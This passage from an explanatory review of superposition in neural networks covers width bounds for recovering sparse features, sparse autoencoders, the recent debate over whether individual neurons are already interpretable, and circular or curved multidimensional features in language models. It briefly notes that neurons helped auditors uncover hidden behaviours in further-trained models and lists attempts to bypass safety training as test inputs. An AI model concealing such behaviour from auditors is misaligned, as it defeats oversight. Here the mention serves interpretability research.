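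A width of order $k^2 \log d$ is provably enough for a fixed ε, and a width of at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is provably necessary. So the required width grows almost with the square of the number of active features, $k$, whereas for basis pursuit it grows in proportion to $k$.

The number of dimensions grows with the square of k because interference from the active features adds up. If each pair of directions overlaps by at most ε/k, then k active features together disturb any reading by at most ε. The coin-flip directions described earlier achieve overlaps of at most ξ with $6\ln(2d)/\xi^2$ dimensions, so setting ξ = ε/k gives $6k^2\ln(2d)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

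No other choice of V and W does much better. The proof uses the fact that the table $V^\top W$ has rank at most m. A low-rank table with entries near 1 on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. This holds for every large enough subset of the features, so interfering pairs are common throughout. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some feature's reading picks up more than ε/k in magnitude from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the reading off by more than ε.

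The argument covers reading directions that differ from the feature directions. In one of Garg and colleagues' constructions, all the feature directions are nearly parallel, but a linear map can still read every feature because each reading direction only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. This construction requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and ε is small, each reading direction has to lie close to its own feature's direction.

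Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't improve the scaling when the task is to tell whether each on-or-off feature is present. A ReLU can't reverse the order of two inputs' weighted sums, so it can't detect a feature that a threshold on the sum would miss. In the toy model, a ReLU recovered two features that no linear readout recovered well, but it did this by making the estimated strengths more accurate, which doesn't help with detection.

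For d = 4,096 features with k = 20 active, the formulas give these values, with natural logarithms and all constants left out:

| Readout | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization, sufficient width | k log(d/k) | 106 |
| One linear map, necessary width | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 711 |
| One linear map, sufficient width | k² log d | 3,327 |

These numbers only illustrate how the formulas scale. With the constant from the coin-flip construction and ε = 1/2, the sufficient width for a linear map is about 86,500, which is useless here because 4,096 dimensions are enough to give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound doesn't strictly apply either, because Garg and colleagues proved it for ε above $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt d$. That threshold is about 3.1 in this example, which is larger than the features themselves. For k = 20 and ε = 1/2, the theorem applies only with more than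 160,000 features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, for a million features with 100 active, sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 falls between the two. The same caution applies to this comparison because it also omits the constants, and the lower bound would again require an error larger than any feature.

Demanding success on every combination also makes the linear problem much harder. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of k active features in advance and then draws the directions at random. Without noise, all d readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − q if

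$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{q} .$$

With d = 4,096, k = 20, ε = 1/2 and q = 0.01, this gives about 2,200 dimensions, compared with 86,500 for the worst case. The required width grows with k instead of k² because random overlaps mostly cancel, whereas the worst case is a set of k features whose interference adds up. A linear readout could therefore work on nearly all inputs and still fail badly on a few combinations of features. Vompa's formula assumes uniformly random directions, which trained networks don't have.

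### How wide the larger network could be

The compressed-sensing formula gives a rough answer for a layer that only stores features. With k = pd, as in the toy model, the required width is of order pd log(1/p). Turning this around,

$$d \approx \frac{m}{p\,\ln(1/p)},$$

again with the constant left out. For m = 768, that is about 17,000 features if p = 0.01 and 110,000 if p = 0.001. If p is one in a million, it is about 56 million. Real features differ in how common they are, and some are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who are only modestly well known, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Without the real values of p, the formula can't say how wide the larger network is.

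A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and computing features takes far more resources than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a limit from a counting argument. The inputs are on-or-off features, at most two of which are on at once. The task is to compute an ordered list of d′ outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of inputs is on together. One architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its weights changing between tasks.

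For d′ distinct pairs there are d′! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(d'!)$ bits, which is of order d′ log d′. A network with a constant number of m × m layers and a constant number of bits per weight holds only order m² bits. It follows that

$$m^2 \gtrsim d' \log d', \qquad \text{so } d' \text{ is at most of order } \frac{m^2}{\log m} .$$

For m = 768, m²/ln m is about 89,000. By contrast, merely storing d′ features, of which a few are active, can take as few as order log d′ dimensions. A slightly more careful form of the limit also holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed share of the inputs, provided that share is less than half.

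If the order of the outputs is irrelevant and the network may make errors, the weights need only order d′ bits, and the limit loosens to order m². A trained network also computes one particular function, which may have a much shorter description than the hardest member of a family. For example, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a single layer from which one linear map can read the AND of every pair of d features, even when the inputs are already in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, the layer's width is of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed k and error. It has about d²/2 outputs, far more than a limit of m²/log m would allow. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the list of outputs is always the same and the weights don't have to specify it.

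Adler and Shavit also show that a network can come close to their limit, using order √d′ log d′ neurons. In the simplest version of the construction, each output is assigned a small random set of neurons. Both of its inputs feed every neuron in the set with weight 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1, so after the ReLU the neuron outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. Other features that use some of the same neurons cause stray activity, but averaging over the set makes this small, and a threshold then removes it. Because every layer does this, errors don't build up over many layers. When more than two features are active, however, the number of neurons needed grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d, and k2ᵏ is about 21 million at k = 20.

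Hänni and colleagues take another route to deep networks, using approximate linear readouts and a correction layer after each computation. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), this lets a network of width m imitate sparse Boolean circuits of width about m^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 768, that would be about 21,000. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is only a proof sketch, and that the two results can't be compared on a single scale because they concern different tasks.

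These results considerably limit the idea that a small network simulates a larger one. A layer might store exponentially many features, but under Adler and Shavit's assumptions it can compute at most about m² new ones. A fully connected network ten times as wide has a hundred times as many weights per layer, so the small network can't simulate every network of that size. It could only simulate one whose weights have a short description, for example because most of them are zero.

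It is also unclear which features should have their own neuron in the larger network. Shi and colleagues report that Hänni and colleagues also found that a linear map can approximately read every pairwise AND from suitable random networks. If everything readable counted as a feature, an untrained network would seem to be simulating an enormous one.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the recovery guarantees above take W as given. For a trained network, researchers have only samples of h, and the usual tool for estimating both the directions and the strengths is a sparse autoencoder. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into n latent strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

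$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(E(h-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i .$$

Training learns the encoder weights E, the biases b and c, and the directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, which form the dictionary. If all goes well, the $u_i$ match the feature directions $w_j$ and the $a_i$ match their strengths. In the original version, training minimizes

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i .$$

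The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength, even when the latent has exactly the right direction. If the true strength is s and the SAE estimates it as a, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is smallest at a = s − λ/2. The TopK variant avoids this underestimate by dropping the penalty. It keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose the sparsity directly, but every token gets the same number of latents, however many features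 are active.

Researchers also have to choose the dictionary size n, because nobody knows d, the number of features. If n is smaller than d, the dictionary can't have a separate entry for every feature. If n is too large, several latents may each represent part of one feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 times the number of neurons, and they analysed one with 4,096 in most detail.

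The loss alone doesn't determine which dictionary is best. Bricken and colleagues hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that described the data with the least total information, but this measure generally didn't match how interpretable the latents looked. They instead combined manual inspection with the reconstruction error, the share of tokens on which each latent was active, and tests on toy models. Some latents stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them to fit activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

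An SAE's encoder is much weaker than the sparse optimization in the theorems. Basis pursuit solves a new problem for each h, while the encoder applies the same weighted sums and ReLU to every input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortized sparse coding. The encoder is trained once and then processes each input quickly, but its output may differ from the exact sparse solution.

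In the triangle example, a single encoding step can't always recover a feature's strength. Suppose a latent should equal 1 whenever the first feature is active at strength 1, whether it occurs alone, with the second feature or with the third. Then adding $w_2$ or $w_3$ to h must leave the encoder's weighted sum unchanged, so the encoder direction must be at right angles to both. But $w_2$ and $w_3$ span the whole plane, so only the zero vector qualifies, and a latent with that encoder direction couldn't respond to any feature. Training can't fix this, but the iterative method handles all three cases.

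Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker encoder because it scales easily to billions of examples and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from h that the network can't access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the network's next step.

Vompa disagrees with that last point. A transformer has many layers, and other researchers have proved that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery. The network may therefore use densely packed features that a one-step encoder can't read. It is unknown whether trained language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection speculative.

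Iterative encoders do better than one-step encoders in some cases. Vompa compared three encoders on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, each with 32 active latents and a dictionary four times the layer's width. Replacing the activations with the one-step TopK encoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next raised the loss by only 0.041. But an encoder that repeatedly adjusts all its latents together did worse with more passes, and raised the loss by 0.132 after 16 passes. On the image model CLIP, both iterative encoders beat the one-step encoder.

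The larger problem seems to be the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known directions and 50 to 10,000 features. They held out certain combinations of features during training, then tested whether each method's estimated strengths could predict whether a particular feature was above 0.5. With the true W, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations for every number of features tested. When they kept the SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

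More data didn't fix the SAEs. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions, did much better on small problems. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its estimates of feature strengths reached a correlation of about 0.98 with the true values after 1,000 samples. But with 5,000 features it failed too, and the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

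On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the same classical method averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The differences are small, and since nobody knows the model's true W, we can't tell from them whether any of the learned directions are the model's own features.

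## The view that individual neurons are already readable

One can always doubt whether a learned dictionary's directions belong to the network or only to the dictionary. Neurons don't raise this doubt, because the network itself computes each one and later layers use its output. Researchers turned to dictionaries because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in October 2026, one of the people who had first described such neurons argued that the field had misread them.

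In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, later worked on automatic explanations of neurons at OpenAI, and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata thinks networks learn only by grouping related things together, and that a network short of neurons just makes its groups broader. The essay describes superposition as a second principle of learning, by which a network that has run out of neurons starts combining unrelated things simply because they don't interfere. Many combinations would work about equally well, so you could learn almost nothing from which things share a neuron.

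### Two famous examples, read again

In InceptionV1, detectors for wheels and windows feed a neuron that detects cars. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spread the car signal over a set of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They interpreted this as a way to save neurons. Photographs rarely show a car and a dog in the same place, so the dog neurons could also represent a car as a particular pattern of activity, and a later neuron could recover it with the right weighted sum.

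If that were right, some later neuron should read the pattern, but Cammarata now reports that nothing does. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Cammarata's team found this by tracing gradients through the circuit and cutting connections. The car signal joins a general "facing forward" signal, which later feeds both the car classifier and the dog classifier. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because researchers judged them by generating images that excite them as strongly as possible, and the optimizer kept getting stuck on dogs. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars.

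Cammarata's team similarly reinterpreted neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They constrained the optimizer to follow the paths that real images take, looked at what suppresses the neuron most, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape. Fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat also excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. This explanation is better than "cats and cars" because it covers images that nobody had in mind when they first described the neuron.

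*Zoom In* showed only one circuit in which a feature seemed to spread over unrelated neurons. Cammarata never saw another and doesn't know of anyone who has published one, so superposition may have lost the example that gave it its name. This does only limited damage to the hypothesis, because the toy models never depended on that circuit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also provides some evidence that other InceptionV1 neurons are mixed, since it found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata's results, as reported by Leiphone, point the other way, with SAE latents responding several times more broadly than the neurons.

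### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's rival explanation for mixed neurons is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron adds cases related to what it already detects, then cases related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In Leiphone's example from vision, a neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers also comes to detect other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

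A chain of short steps can connect almost any two concepts. If rapeseed and broccoli count as related, it's hard to name a pair that doesn't. An explanation of how a neuron's responses are linked is therefore weak evidence if it was made up after seeing them. Watching the neuron acquire its responses one at a time gives much better evidence. Cammarata reports doing this while retraining the original InceptionV1, and found that the least readable neurons added responses related to the ones they already had, rather than random ones. A sharper test would check whether the responses of one neuron are more closely related to each other than the responses of randomly chosen neurons are.

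But relatedness alone isn't enough to decide between the two explanations, because features that share a neuron in superposition can be related. In Prieto and colleagues' toy network, related words had overlapping directions, so a neuron would also respond to families of related words. The practical problem remains too, because if a neuron fires for both "iy" and "do it yourself", a later layer that needs only one of them has to use other neurons to tell them apart.

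### InceptionV1, rebuilt

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Some researchers now build architectures to be readable, but nobody had designed these improvements for that purpose. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) describes the new version as a ConvNeXt, a modern image network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

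This is a problem for the view that the late layers of InceptionV1 were unreadable because they had too many features for their neurons. The new network was about the same size and learned from the same photographs, so a shortage of neurons should have affected it too. Elhage and colleagues had cited the growing number of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers as a sign that superposition carries over to real networks, and the retraining suggests another explanation. But residual connections also give the network another place to carry information, so some features may now be crowded together there instead of in the neurons.

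Older architectures do seem harder to read neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an even earlier image network, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This fits Cammarata's account but doesn't show that architecture is the cause.

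Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were readable, though they should have been hard to interpret if networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they have too few neurons. One "curves and loops" neuron did the work of ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

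However, the toy models don't clearly predict that unrelated features would mix here. In those models, unrelated features share dimensions when they are rare, while a network with too few dimensions drops or merges common features. Curves are presumably among the most common things in photographs. Narrowing a late layer, where features are more specific, would be a harder test of superposition.

### Counting jobs in a language model

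Neurons in language models used to look much less interpretable than those in image models. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that the OpenAI project could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many also have minor uses related to it. Around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with trillions of parameters.

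A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In older networks with a ReLU, a neuron's output is either zero or positive, but many recent language models use gated neurons, whose output can also be negative. If z is the vector that the MLP reads, such a neuron computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\langle g, z\rangle)\,\langle r, z\rangle$$

and adds a times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the first factor works mostly as a gate that is open or nearly closed. The second factor can have either sign. A neuron can therefore respond to one kind of text by adding its output vector, and to another kind by subtracting it.

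If a neuron's positive pole detects one thing and its negative pole detects something unrelated, the audit would count two clean poles, even though this is the toy model's opposite pair. A layer of m neurons could therefore hold up to 2m features even if every pole detected only one thing.

The 90% also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, because weak activations add more topics to most neurons. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Other choices are whether to set the cutoff by percentile or as a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Errors can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only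 earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations.

DeepTech cautions against comparing the 90% with the earlier 1.7%, because the models, tools and standards all changed. A more useful test is whether an explanation predicts new cases. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, AI agents used the written explanations to compose texts that should activate the neuron, and similar texts that should not. Among explanations that could be scored, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts. This is good evidence that the explanations capture something specific. But an explanation can pass this test even if the neuron also responds to something else, because the agents only write texts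 based on the explanation they are given.

### What neurons do when they fire strongly

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, gave firmer quantitative evidence for the view. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each block of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

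Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If this holds generally, researchers who ignore weak activations miss little of what the model does on average text.

Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what each neuron's strong activations are for by tracing which earlier neurons drive them and which later neurons use the output. They then grouped similar cases into modes. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts can therefore have a single mode, if it plays the same part in the computation each time. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron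 mainly handles Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

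The 95% is less impressive than the 73%, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about, say, Colorado. It also matters how well the same methods work on directions that aren't neurons, because capable agents might find a plausible pattern in any random mixture of neurons. High scores would then reflect the agents' ability more than any property of neurons. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore better evidence that neurons are special units than any score for neurons alone. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes.

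### What a neuron writes

Most early studies described neurons by the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead, using a tool called the J-lens to interpret the output vectors. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though its inputs make it look polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention the name.

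In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to switch off many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. So the model spreads a fact over many neurons, but the fact is still readable.

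The 1% figure concerns only concepts contributed *at once*. A neuron would still be mixed if its output vector leaned towards two unrelated concepts and later layers used one in some contexts and the other elsewhere.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) start from a less optimistic assumption about the same Llama model. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into finer directions, called vocabulary channels, without using any text. They noticed that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis when projected onto the model's vocabulary, meaning they are linked strongly to a few words and hardly at all to the rest. ROTATE therefore searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that maximize this kurtosis. Splitting neurons would be less useful if most of them already corresponded to one concept.

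Neurons can be useful without being perfectly clean. The companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

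### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who trace a computation through a model want to explain it with as few parts as possible, and explanations built from SAE latents had seemed to need far fewer parts than those built from neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this difference arose because earlier studies had used the MLP's output, after the weights that write it into the residual stream. The coordinates there are arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect them to be sparse. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations before those weights and got circuits about a hundred times smaller.

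Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which needs a singular verb. To test a circuit C, they replaced every neuron outside it with that neuron's average value. Let s be how strongly the model prefers the correct form of the verb over the wrong one. A circuit's faithfulness is then

$$\frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(\text{full model}) - s(\varnothing)},$$

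where ∅ means that every neuron has its average value. It equals 1 when the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, in which they removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

They chose neurons by estimating each one's effect on s from 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the circuits on 40 others. With the standard estimate, neurons still did slightly worse than latents. A more accurate estimate closed the gap, and about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. In another task, which asks for the capital of the state that contains a given city, small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

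This removes one practical reason for preferring SAEs. It doesn't show that the 200 neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron that helps with agreement can also do something unrelated on other texts.

### Larger models, routers and unusual texts

The first reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. The later studies partly address Potts's objection, since they test descriptions against new data. They don't really address Hilton's, because labeling every neuron still falls far short of explaining how the neurons work together.

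*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied by measuring how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. It tested 23 open models, 17 dense (without experts) and six mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
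|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower share is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

"Sparse" can therefore be a misleading description of how much there is to read. Accounting for nearly all of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 would mean going through 286,000 neurons. That count doesn't show that any of them is hard to read. It is also consistent with the small circuit for subject-verb agreement, because two hundred neurons can explain one choice between two verb forms, while the budget covers everything the model uses to predict the next token.

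Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because of the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If those tokens are similar, the neurons will look selective even if they would respond to many other things. To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two models, the neurons then looked almost as selective as before. They have not run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

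That model also has a shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they removed weak activations. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. When they ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12%. The main result still holds, though the number is less striking. The group has also announced a labelling study that will test the 90% estimate directly.

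All these figures depend on the texts that researchers feed to the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is most valuable for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on texts unlike ordinary documents. Examples include patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around safety training. Shone and Dunlap note that one of the original objections to neurons was earlier researchers' finding that a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset.

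The choice of texts matters especially for superposition because the hypothesis mainly concerns rare features, which have little effect on average loss. If a feature appears in one token out of a million, a model could lose it completely with no visible change in its average loss. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could therefore include many rare features stored across many neurons. Even if a large majority of neurons are clean, there could still be some superposition among the rest. Elhage and colleagues' network for computing absolute values, for example, had both clean and mixed neurons.

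### Crowded neurons and a crowded residual stream

The neuron studies contradict one claim often made for the superposition hypothesis, that most neurons in a language model mix unrelated features because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. A layer with more features than neurons must have some mixed neurons, so finding fewer mixed neurons leaves less room for extra features, apart from the factor of two that poles allow. Cammarata's estimate is preliminary, but the later studies make it hard to maintain that neurons are generally useless as units of analysis.

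Perfectly readable neurons would be consistent with heavy superposition in the residual stream, and Linsefors (2026) expects this combination in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks with 14,336 neurons each, and all of them write into a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide, so at most 4,096 of their 459,000 output vectors can be at right angles to one another. If even a twentieth of the neurons each wrote a different concept, there would be about 23,000 concepts, and their directions would have to overlap. The neurons could also write far fewer distinct concepts, because many of them may add the same one, as the "John" neuron does for two different facts.

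## The view that many concepts are not single directions

The estimate that 23,000 concepts share a stream 4,096 numbers wide assumes that each concept takes up one direction. Some researchers think this assumption is wrong for some of what networks represent. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A dictionary whose entries are single directions can only represent such a concept by splitting it across several entries.

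### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature have several coordinates instead of one strength. They count a feature as multidimensional only if it is irreducible, because otherwise anyone could bundle two unrelated features and call the pair a single two-dimensional feature. A feature is reducible if you can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that are either independent, with p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active on the same input. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place might be independent, and breeds of dog, with one axis per breed, are never active together.

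Points spread evenly around a circle can't be split in either way. A point at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the axes doesn't help, since a circle looks the same from every angle. One coordinate also can't be zero for a sizeable share of the points, because a straight line meets a circle at most twice. The seven days of the week are a less clear case, since a line can pass through two of the seven points. Engels and colleagues therefore treat whether a feature can be split as a matter of degree. They measure the smallest statistical dependence between the coordinates over all rotations, and the largest share of points that lie close to a single line.

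To find the circles, they grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. Three of the 1,000 groups showed the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. The radius varied with how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

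A network can represent a concept as a circle without using the circle for anything. In Prieto and colleagues' toy network, the months formed a circle merely because neighbouring months tend to occur together. GPT-2 has a circle for the days of the week, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, which is about chance. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143.

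Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models used their circles by moving the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole layer did, so the plane alone carried nearly all the information about the starting day that the model needed. They also moved the vector to positions inside and outside the circle that no real day occupies, and Mistral's answers indicated that it determines the day from the angle.

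The plane that the SAE had found in layer 8 also worked. In that layer it did slightly worse than a plane fitted directly to the task, but it still worked in layer 6, where the fitted plane had almost no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting.

Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed between Monday and Tuesday. This would happen if the model represents time continuously, but also if it adds separate "Monday" and "Tuesday" features, which weakens the evidence for a continuous representation.

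### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer case of a network needing more than one dimension. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, which don't come with character counts. To determine whether the next word fits, it has to compute how many characters the current line holds and compare this with the width of earlier lines.

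Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than lying along one direction. A linear probe still predicts the count very well after the first layer, with an R² of 0.985. Swapping one count's average for another's within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions did much harm only where a line break came next.

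One reason for the extra dimensions is that they make it easier to tell counts apart. If the vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 lay along a single ray, spaced widely enough to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale vectors before using them, which removes differences in length. Vectors along a curve can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart.

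The other reason is that the model has to compare two quantities. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, scores a pair of tokens with a product of their vectors. If the current count i and the line width k each lay along one direction, the score would be proportional to i × k. It would keep rising with i and have no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that each number sits on a circle, at an angle ω times its value, and that the head turns the count by a further ωε. The score is then

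$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which peaks ε characters before the limit, whatever the line width. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. There are several such heads with different offsets. One of them alone would respond in nearly the same way to 5 and to 17 remaining characters.

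### A curve in a dictionary of single directions

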